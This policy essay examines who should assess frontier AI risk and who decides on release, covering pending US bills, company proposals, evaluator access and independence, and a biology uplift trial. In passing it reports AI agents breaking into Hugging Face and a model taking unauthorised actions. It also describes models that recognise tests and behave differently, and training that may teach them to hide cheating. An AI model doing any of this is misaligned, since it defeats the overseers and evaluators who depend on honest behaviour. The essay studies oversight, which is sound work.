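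Whether this power covers Heron depends largely on the word "imminent". The bill's definition is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. A 3% yearly chance of such an incident is arguably a present risk from the day Heron goes on sale. But the Secretary could also conclude that an incident this unlikely in any given year is not impending. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, so a Secretary worried about losing might prefer the narrower reading.

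Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary used the power. But the summary from Trahan's office mentions no duty for the Secretary to explain a decision not to act on a referral. A verifier could therefore send the most serious warning the bill provides for and get less of a public answer than the NTSB gets to its safety recommendations.

The FRONTIER Act also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This should discourage verifiers from being lenient with the companies that pay them, but it could also lead them to record even minor doubts, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

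Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, credits the bill's sponsors with including a way to halt deployment but objects that the bill leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for making companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This seems right for Heron, because a 3% risk calls for something like a vetted release, and an emergency order is a clumsy way to get one.

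Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new ones. The first change matters for the bill's chances because the original would have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that overriding state law is the most contested part of the wider package. None of the reported changes would give anyone a veto over Heron's release.

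#### Acting only on someone else's finding

Anthropic suggests that an agency could step in when one of four things has gone wrong:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

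The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. These remedies mostly apply after a release. Heron might be on sale before the agency acted, and the ban would then hold back the developer's next model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, calls for authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and this version relies heavily on deterrence.

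Anthropic suggests, as one safeguard against overreach, that the agency could act only on these violations and never on its own assessment of the risk. This would separate assessor from decider more strictly than most of the regulators in earlier sections do. The agency could act on the evaluator's figure of 3% a year, even though the developer disputes it, if that counts as "significant", a word Anthropic doesn't define.

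Suppose the positions were reversed, and the evaluator cleared Heron while the agency's own scientists came up with the 3%. Under the restriction, the agency couldn't act on that figure. It could only argue that the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time, which would turn an honest disagreement about risk into an attack on the evaluator's credentials. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations. If the same agency did the enforcing, the restriction would barely constrain it, because it could write the finding it needed.

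Still, the restriction makes it harder for an official to hurt a particular company. Such an official can always find something alarming about the company's newest model, but the restriction requires a finding from somebody else. Anthropic also suggests that the agency should have to persuade a court before it can impose anything, which would help too.

#### The NSA's recommendations

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a veto before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would get access to each covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. If the NSA recommended limiting Heron to vetted customers, the developer could still argue for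 0.3%, but in most cases it would have to vet its customers or keep Heron off the market.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, since knowing which power stations are vulnerable would help anyone estimate the damage Heron might do. But an intelligence agency would probably classify much of its reasoning, so outsiders would struggle to tell a sound recommendation from an overcautious one. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and might want to use a model that is good at this.

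The review would also cover only whether a model could help with serious cyber threats or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A reviewer who kept to that scope might have had no recommendation to make about the unauthorised actions reported in GPT-6.1 Astra.

A shutdown power like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't by itself oblige anyone to do anything with a finding. The Department of Homeland Security could act on the 3% estimate, or prefer the developer's 0.3% and take no action against Heron. The power would be most useful once a model was already causing harm, when nobody would have time to commission an evaluation. It might conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress wanted both bills, it would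 have to decide which department could order a shutdown.

### When the clock runs out

OpenAI would have the law set CAISI a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it was short of people, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty, so Heron would go on sale with its biological weapons tests half finished.

In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) considers this the design's crucial weakness. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and several companies could unintentionally overwhelm CAISI by releasing models in the same month. Khan notes that an earlier congressional draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its current budget. She expects a greater shortage of people than of computers, because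 running tests is fairly cheap and the experts who design them can earn far more in industry.

The American AI Security Act has the same default, although it is otherwise much stricter. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency could hold back Heron with a recommendation during those 60 days, but if the government still hadn't finished its review by then, the developer could go ahead.

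Under Anthropic's option, the evaluator's lack of time counts against the developer. An agency could seek a fine, or a ban on the developer's next model, because the evaluator had to stop halfway. This default is the opposite of OpenAI's, but it doesn't automatically block the release. The agency may choose not to act, so Heron's developer could still release the model and take the legal risk. It's also unclear what would happen if the evaluator had plenty of time and wasted it, since Anthropic lists giving too little time as a violation but doesn't list slow work by the evaluator. The agency might then have to rely on the rule that developers must complete and publish the evaluation.

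The two companies' defaults partly reflect who would control the delay. Anthropic's evaluator would normally be a private organisation hired by the developer, who could hire it earlier or postpone the release. OpenAI's evaluator would be a government office, and a company can't make Congress pay for more staff. Holding up Heron for a year because CAISI can't fill its vacancies seems unfair to the developer, but releasing it untested would put the risk on the public, which has even less say over CAISI's hiring.

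Under a 1976 American law, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA and then wait 90 days, or up to 180 if the agency extended the review. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could start production, even if the agency hadn't finished examining the chemical. Congress reversed the default in 2016, so the EPA now has to reach a conclusion about every new chemical before anyone can make it. The EPA has missed the 90-day limit for most of them since, and companies have to wait while it works through its backlog. Manufacturers complain about reviews that take more than a year.

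The FDA's approvals cluster just before its deadlines, even though a drug stays off the market if its review runs late. An AI assessor that lost its power when a deadline passed would have a stronger reason to rush, and might well issue a vague adverse finding just to keep its influence over the decision.

Automatic release also rewards a developer for cooperating slowly. If Heron's developer took three weeks to give the assessor working access, it would use up most of a 30-day review. A law could prevent this by starting the review period only once that access works and pausing it whenever the assessor is waiting for an answer.

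Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. That would help if an evaluation needs another two weeks, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the extra time runs out. The American AI Security Act already contains an extension and still ends in automatic release.

The default could instead depend on which tests are missing. Heron's assessor has finished the hacking tests, so the developer could sell the model for ordinary use while blocking requests about dangerous pathogens until the biological tests are done. This would work only if the blocks held, which the assessor would need to check first, and it wouldn't work for a model that anyone could download. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies be barred from using frontier systems that haven't undergone a recognised evaluation. Under that rule, the public could buy Heron while federal agencies could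 not use it, unless another recognised evaluator had examined it.

### Does somebody need the power to say no?

Khan argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission isn't really a gate. She thinks CAISI would in practice be a well-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule. She accepts that publicity before a release and lawsuits after it would be enough for most of what the blueprint covers. But a court can't undo an engineered epidemic, and publishing a warning doesn't stop the release.

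OpenAI's main reply is that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". That is a good reason to have several assessors, since one may catch what another misses, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to block a release. Under Anthropic's option and the FRONTIER Act, various outside organisations could assess models and a separate public body could act on their findings.

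The danger of abuse is a better argument against giving CAISI a veto, and Khan agrees that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. A president who could hold up a company's main product through an agency as weak as CAISI would have great power over that company. But denying CAISI a veto removes only part of this problem, because a president could still press it to soften its advice or publish nothing.

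Gottheimer has responded to the charge of overreach by saying, "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," according to New Jersey 101.5. The time limits in his bill support this claim, since the NSA could not delay a model indefinitely by failing to finish its assessment, but they don't protect a developer from a bad recommendation made on time.

The safeguards in the other proposals mostly limit how a public body could use its power. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire, and the Secretary has to defend them at a hearing if the developer asks for one. Anthropic suggests holding equally capable models to the same standards and letting developers challenge penalties quickly in court. If a catastrophe looked imminent, the agency could act first and seek a court's approval afterwards. These rules could make a power to block much less dangerous, but they depend on a judge being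 able to resolve a dispute between estimates of 3% and 0.3% in a few weeks. Judges settle disputes between experts, but seldom about a product that nobody has used yet.

Support for such a power extends beyond AI specialists. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report. The new majority hasn't decided how to handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel that would take the subject away from them.

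Another way to limit discretion is to fix the consequences before anyone tests the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. An assessor would determine Heron's level, and the safeguards would follow. Officials would have less room to favour a friendly company, and the developer would know before it started training which safeguards each level would require.

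The argument over 3% and 0.3% would then become an argument over Heron's level, with just as much money at stake. But officials would have chosen the safeguards without knowing whose model they would apply to. They also wouldn't have known what the model could do. A list of hazards written in 2026 could easily miss the one that matters in 2028, so someone would still need the authority to act on a finding that fits none of the levels.

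## Can an assessor be independent if it needs the developer's access?

All of these proposals assume that an assessor can find out what Heron can do. How much the assessor learns depends on what Heron's developer lets it see, and the developer can usually refuse access. An assessor may therefore need the goodwill of the company it is judging, even if that company doesn't fund it.

### What each level of access can show

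| Access | What an assessor could learn about Heron | What could still mislead the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | What an ordinary customer can get Heron to do | Heron may refuse a task that it is able to do |
| A version without safeguards | What Heron could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards | Heron may recognise the test and behave differently |
| Internal reasoning and weights | Whether Heron recognised the test or tried to deceive the testers | The written reasoning may not match what drives the behaviour |
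| Training records and internal logs | Whether training rewarded deception, and how Heron has behaved inside the company | The records may be incomplete |
| Staff interviews | What worries the engineers, and what the records leave out | Staff may be afraid to talk |

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the non-profit has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models, without their makers' involvement. But suppose the public version of Heron completes only 12 of the 50 hacking exercises. An outside tester can't tell whether Heron lacks the skill for the others or its safeguards blocked them. If she could also test a copy without safeguards, and it completed 31, she would know that the safeguards accounted for 19 of the failures.

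Even then, she would need to know whether Heron was behaving normally. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. A tester who can read the reasoning a model writes before answering may find a remark that it is probably being tested. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR this raw reasoning from their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Researchers who have the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can also look for signs of deception that don't appear in the written reasoning.

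Training records matter because a developer can accidentally train a model to hide a fault. If the developer penalised Heron every time its reasoning mentioned cheating, Heron might have stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. The finished model could look the same in both cases, so an assessor would need to know what the developer penalised and how Heron's behaviour changed during training.

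An outsider has almost no way to study how fast a company's unreleased models are improving. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

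Inside access also lets an assessor compare a company's public statements with its internal assessments. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was not false, but it would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

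Some questions remain open at every level of access. The developer has no records that show how many criminals would choose to use Heron. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about what a model will do in other settings.

### How the developer gains influence

Lack of time is the most obvious pressure on outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit that schedule, then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade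 Research, another evaluation group, said outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Evaluators accept these terms because, as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR, the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses them loses its chance to see the model, while the developer can still release it on schedule. The developer also may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, and it doesn't have to explain why.

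Financial ties also threaten an assessor's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its contribution. Another part of Accenture has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a damning evaluation could hurt Accenture's sales. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it was supposed to audit, and ignored signs of fraud there.

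METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. AI companies do let METR use their models for free, and METR has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations with them "cordial".

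METR has also disclosed that it works out of a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that checks safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

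Evaluators may also be thinking about their next job or about selling their company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down and later became one of OpenAI's evaluators. Refusing that much money is a point in its favour, but a less principled firm might have written its reports with the buyer in mind.

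Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. A developer could try several evaluators and keep the most lenient, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". So far neither company seems to have done this. Both picked METR, which has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

### The pledges to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The companies had to negotiate what this meant, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

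Anthropic's terms with METR, announced on 15 October, come close to the original pledge. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it removed.

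METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio found a serious flaw, Anthropic could stop it from publishing that finding.

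Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes access that the company grants by choice, and no law would stop it from withdrawing that access.

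OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether they have tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run.
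- Transluce, a research non-profit, will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will monitor training runs and examine the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's evaluators get training data and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

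Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an assessor's independence depends on the details. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the evidence least likely to appear in records.

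#### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic began before the September pledges, under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

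Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. This is a serious argument, because publishing the evidence might have increased the risk METR was assessing. But withholding it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't judge which consideration mattered more for any particular deletion. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could check that reading without publishing anything secret.

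### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI requested the best-known outside investigation of 2026, into how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a contractor prepared the report, and METR said it took no payment for the work. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published the report on 26 August, and its *Featured Research* lists the work as a "brief independent investigation" carried out in partnership with OpenAI.

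Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later said that METR had revealed the scale of the incident. Without OpenAI's records, METR could not have studied how the agents reasoned and worked together. But the investigators had no independent way to check for activity that OpenAI had failed to record or didn't share. They also could not have compelled access if OpenAI had not invited them. A break-in at another company was likely to become public, which gave OpenAI a reason to explain itself. But if agents misbehave only inside OpenAI, there may be no outside victim to complain.

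### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, without saying what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned remaining employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with such groups.

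OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in a public letter. It also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and remained committed to embedding evaluators. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

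Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never learned the details. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. But whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because evaluators learn little from interviewing frightened employees, and Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

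OpenAI's terms with Apollo may add to that fear. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they talk substantively. Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer knows that her team threw out an embarrassing test result. Under such a rule, her employer would learn that she wanted to talk before she could explain what happened. Her position would be similar to that of a Boeing engineer who found a problem for the FAA but still depended on Boeing for her career. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to remain anonymous.

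### A legal right to look

A law that gave evaluators access would reduce the developer's power over them more than any other remedy. If Heron's developer had to admit a qualified evaluator and faced a fine for obstructing it, the evaluator could complain about a four-day test without risking its future access. NPR reports that no law yet requires outside evaluations of this kind, although the EU AI Office can demand access to a model for itself or for experts it appoints.

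The value of a right of access would depend on its terms. The framework that Anthropic published in June would give an evaluator an unredacted risk report, reasonable answers to its questions and access to the developer's most capable models. It doesn't mention access to training records or private interviews with staff, so it would guarantee less than Anthropic now gives METR voluntarily. It would ban retaliation against employees who report problems to the authorities or "other appropriate recipients", but it doesn't specify whether an evaluator is one. Naming evaluators as recipients would be an easy way to help Heron's engineer.

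A right of access does not make evaluators independent of the government, and could make them more dependent on it, because someone has to decide who qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers, and California has recently created a registry of AI auditors. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that private verifiers would need licences and the authority to compel disclosure, so the system would reorganise state oversight more than replace it. An official who wanted a gentler report on a favoured company could threaten an evaluator's licence. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit that power but not remove it.

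### Who pays, and who picks

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An evaluator could then criticise Heron without losing a client. But the money would still come from the industry, and developers could withhold it if they all disliked the fund's work, so payments would need to be compulsory. Government funding would avoid this dependence on developers, but ministers can also cut a budget after an unwelcome finding, as the fate of IRIS suggests.

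Pooled funding would help paid evaluators like Accenture more than it would help METR, which already refuses payment from developers. Anthropic could redact most of METR's key evidence because it controlled the information, and it could have done the same if a public fund had paid METR's salaries.

Anthropic suggests that government agencies prevent evaluator shopping by rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning and assigning the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. If three organisations can test Heron's knowledge of biology and one is lenient, a developer that can choose will get the lenient one, but random assignment reduces the chance of that to one in three. The scheme makes evaluators depend less on the developer's favour but more on the agency that rates them. It would also work poorly in specialities with only one or two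 competent evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate evaluators after a set period, which limits cosy relationships but requires each new team to learn the company's systems from scratch.

Cooling-off periods address a narrower problem. If an evaluator had to wait two years before taking a job at Heron's developer, she would have less reason to please it now. The rule wouldn't affect her friendships there, or any shares she still held from an earlier job. It might also discourage the best candidates from becoming evaluators, since AI companies are the other main employers of people with their skills. Officials who test models would need the same rule, because they can move to AI companies too, but it wouldn't protect them from pressure by a minister.

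### Publishing disagreement, or using government testers

A right to publish disagreement doesn't give an evaluator more access, but it makes the limits of that access visible. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators say whether they disagree with any key claim in a risk report and whether its redactions were appropriate. METR already does some of this. In May it released both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026), so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

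This right protects an evaluator's conclusions from the developer if the developer can't redact them. It can also protect them from the government if the evaluator is private and its evidence hasn't been classified by the government. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next visit may hesitate to use it, so the right works best alongside guaranteed access.

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they can combine test results with secret intelligence about criminals and hostile states. But working for a government doesn't by itself give them access. UK AISI relies on developers' consent, so it has to stay on reasonable terms with them, much as METR does.

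Government testers are also the least independent of the government. CAISI works within a department that promotes American industry, and it stopped publishing its research without any developer redacting it. If it were the only evaluator, a president who wanted Heron on the market could suppress an alarming result. A private evaluator with its own access and a right to publish could reveal that result, and a government tester could pursue questions that a private one was afraid to ask. Both would still lack any records that Heron's developer never kept, unless the law also required developers to keep them.

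## Does separation help or hurt when the evidence is thin?

Even with complete access and good records, assessors would often have little evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts don't yet agree on the best methods for modelling AI risks. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do the same for a model that people use for almost anything.

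The shortage of evidence strengthens the case for separate assessors, but it also strengthens the case for having assessors and deciders work together.

### Why weak evidence favours separation

Strong evidence limits how much a decision-maker can sway a finding. If an aircraft part has failed three times in a million flights, an executive who wants a lower failure rate has to get someone to falsify the records. When the evidence is weak, several estimates are defensible, and the executive only has to influence which ones the assessors use.

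Suppose assessors have five reasonable ways to estimate how many extra cyberattacks Heron would cause each year, and get 20, 35, 50, 80 and 120. An executive asks them to recheck the two highest estimates. They find real weaknesses, as they would in any of the five, and drop both. The highest estimate falls from 120 attacks ($48 million in damage) to 50 ($20 million), so Heron now meets the developer's $30 million limit. If the executive had questioned the two lowest estimates instead, the assessors would have dropped those, and the range would have been $20 million to $48 million. Nobody lied in either case, and an outsider who checked the final calculation would find nothing wrong with it.

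Experience may not expose the bias either. People notice within weeks if a weather forecaster predicts sunshine too often. But if an assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% when it is actually 3%, there is about a 74% chance that ten years will pass without one.

Separation takes the choice among estimates away from the executive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. Setting the limits in advance matters because a decision-maker who can't change the estimate might otherwise change the limit. But the developer's staff would still choose among the five estimates, so the auditors would need to ask which ones the staff had dropped.

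Separate assessors have biases too. People who take jobs testing AI for catastrophic risks probably worry about those risks more than most, and weak evidence leaves as much room for their expectations as for an executive's. Their bias is less likely to depend on one company's launch dates, and a second assessor with different expectations can challenge it. Still, anyone who thinks assessors generally exaggerate the danger will find separation less attractive when there is little evidence to check their claims against.

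### Why weak evidence favours contact

People who know little about a risk often start with the wrong question. An assessor might spend three weeks measuring how well Heron writes malware and discover in passing that Heron is much better at imitating a company's staff on the phone. The decider knows whether the developer could sell Heron without its voice feature, so she can tell the assessor whether to spend the last week testing that feature instead. If separation keeps them from talking, she will get a precise answer about malware and learn very little about the feature she could remove.

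Jackson and colleagues think that questions about who builds and validates an AI risk model, and how much they disclose, can't be cleanly separated from technical questions about the model's structure and evidence.

American thinking about risk moved in this direction after the 1983 report. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a National Research Council committee criticised treating the description of a risk as a summary that scientists write for officials after the analysis. The committee wanted officials, scientists and the people affected to agree early on what problem they were trying to solve, and to return to that discussion as results arrived.

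A later committee turned this idea into a procedure in *Science and Decisions* (2009). EPA had asked for advice when some of its assessments were taking more than ten years. Under the committee's plan, managers and assessors would first discuss the problem, the options and the kind of assessment they needed to choose among them. Once the assessors had finished, the managers would check whether the assessment helped them compare the options and, if it didn't, ask for more work before deciding. An assessor who followed this plan wouldn't spend a year narrowing a range if every value in it led to the same decision.

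The 2009 committee kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management and warned against letting managers' preferences improperly influence an assessment. Its report therefore supports frequent contact between assessors and managers more than it supports merging their jobs.

Contact is risky because a decider can change the estimate by changing what the assessors examine. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts the organisation emphasises and whom it consults. If Heron's executives tell the assessors to ignore criminals who break into vetted customers' accounts, the estimate will fall without anyone arguing about a number. That instruction might be a sensible way to focus the work or an attempt to hide a risk. Assessors will find it harder to tell which when the evidence is weak, because nobody knows yet which scenarios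 matter most.

### What 153 beginners in a laboratory can show

One of the best studies of AI and biological risk shows how thin the evidence can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Language models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether that knowledge would help people with little laboratory experience.

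The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

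Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the beginners' chances of finishing or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate because far fewer people succeeded than the 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group that the researchers had expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

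After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. People with AI tended to get further through each task, though both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

A developer that wanted to release a model could truthfully report that AI made no significant difference to the main result. An official who wanted to restrict the model could truthfully report that AI might make success 2.6 times as likely. An assessor could cube the unrounded task estimate of 1.42, because an attacker must succeed at three tasks, and get nearly 3. But the researchers' own model put the improvement for the three-task sequence at only 1.32. This supports separation, because a decision-maker who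 also did the assessment could choose whichever result favored her decision, all from data on the same 153 people.

A careful assessor could report that few beginners finished the sequence with or without the AI models of mid-2025, and that those models probably helped somewhat with individual tasks. She should give the 1.4 estimate with its full interval and mention that the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. She should also say that they didn't test newer models or people's ability to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. If she believes newer models would help more, she can say so, but she should label this as her judgement and explain it.

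The decider would still have to choose whether to act on 1.4 or on the top of the interval, and whether to restrict a model now or pay for a larger trial and wait. She would also have to judge how much help to legitimate biologists would justify the extra risk, which couldn't be settled by better statistics, even if they narrowed the interval.

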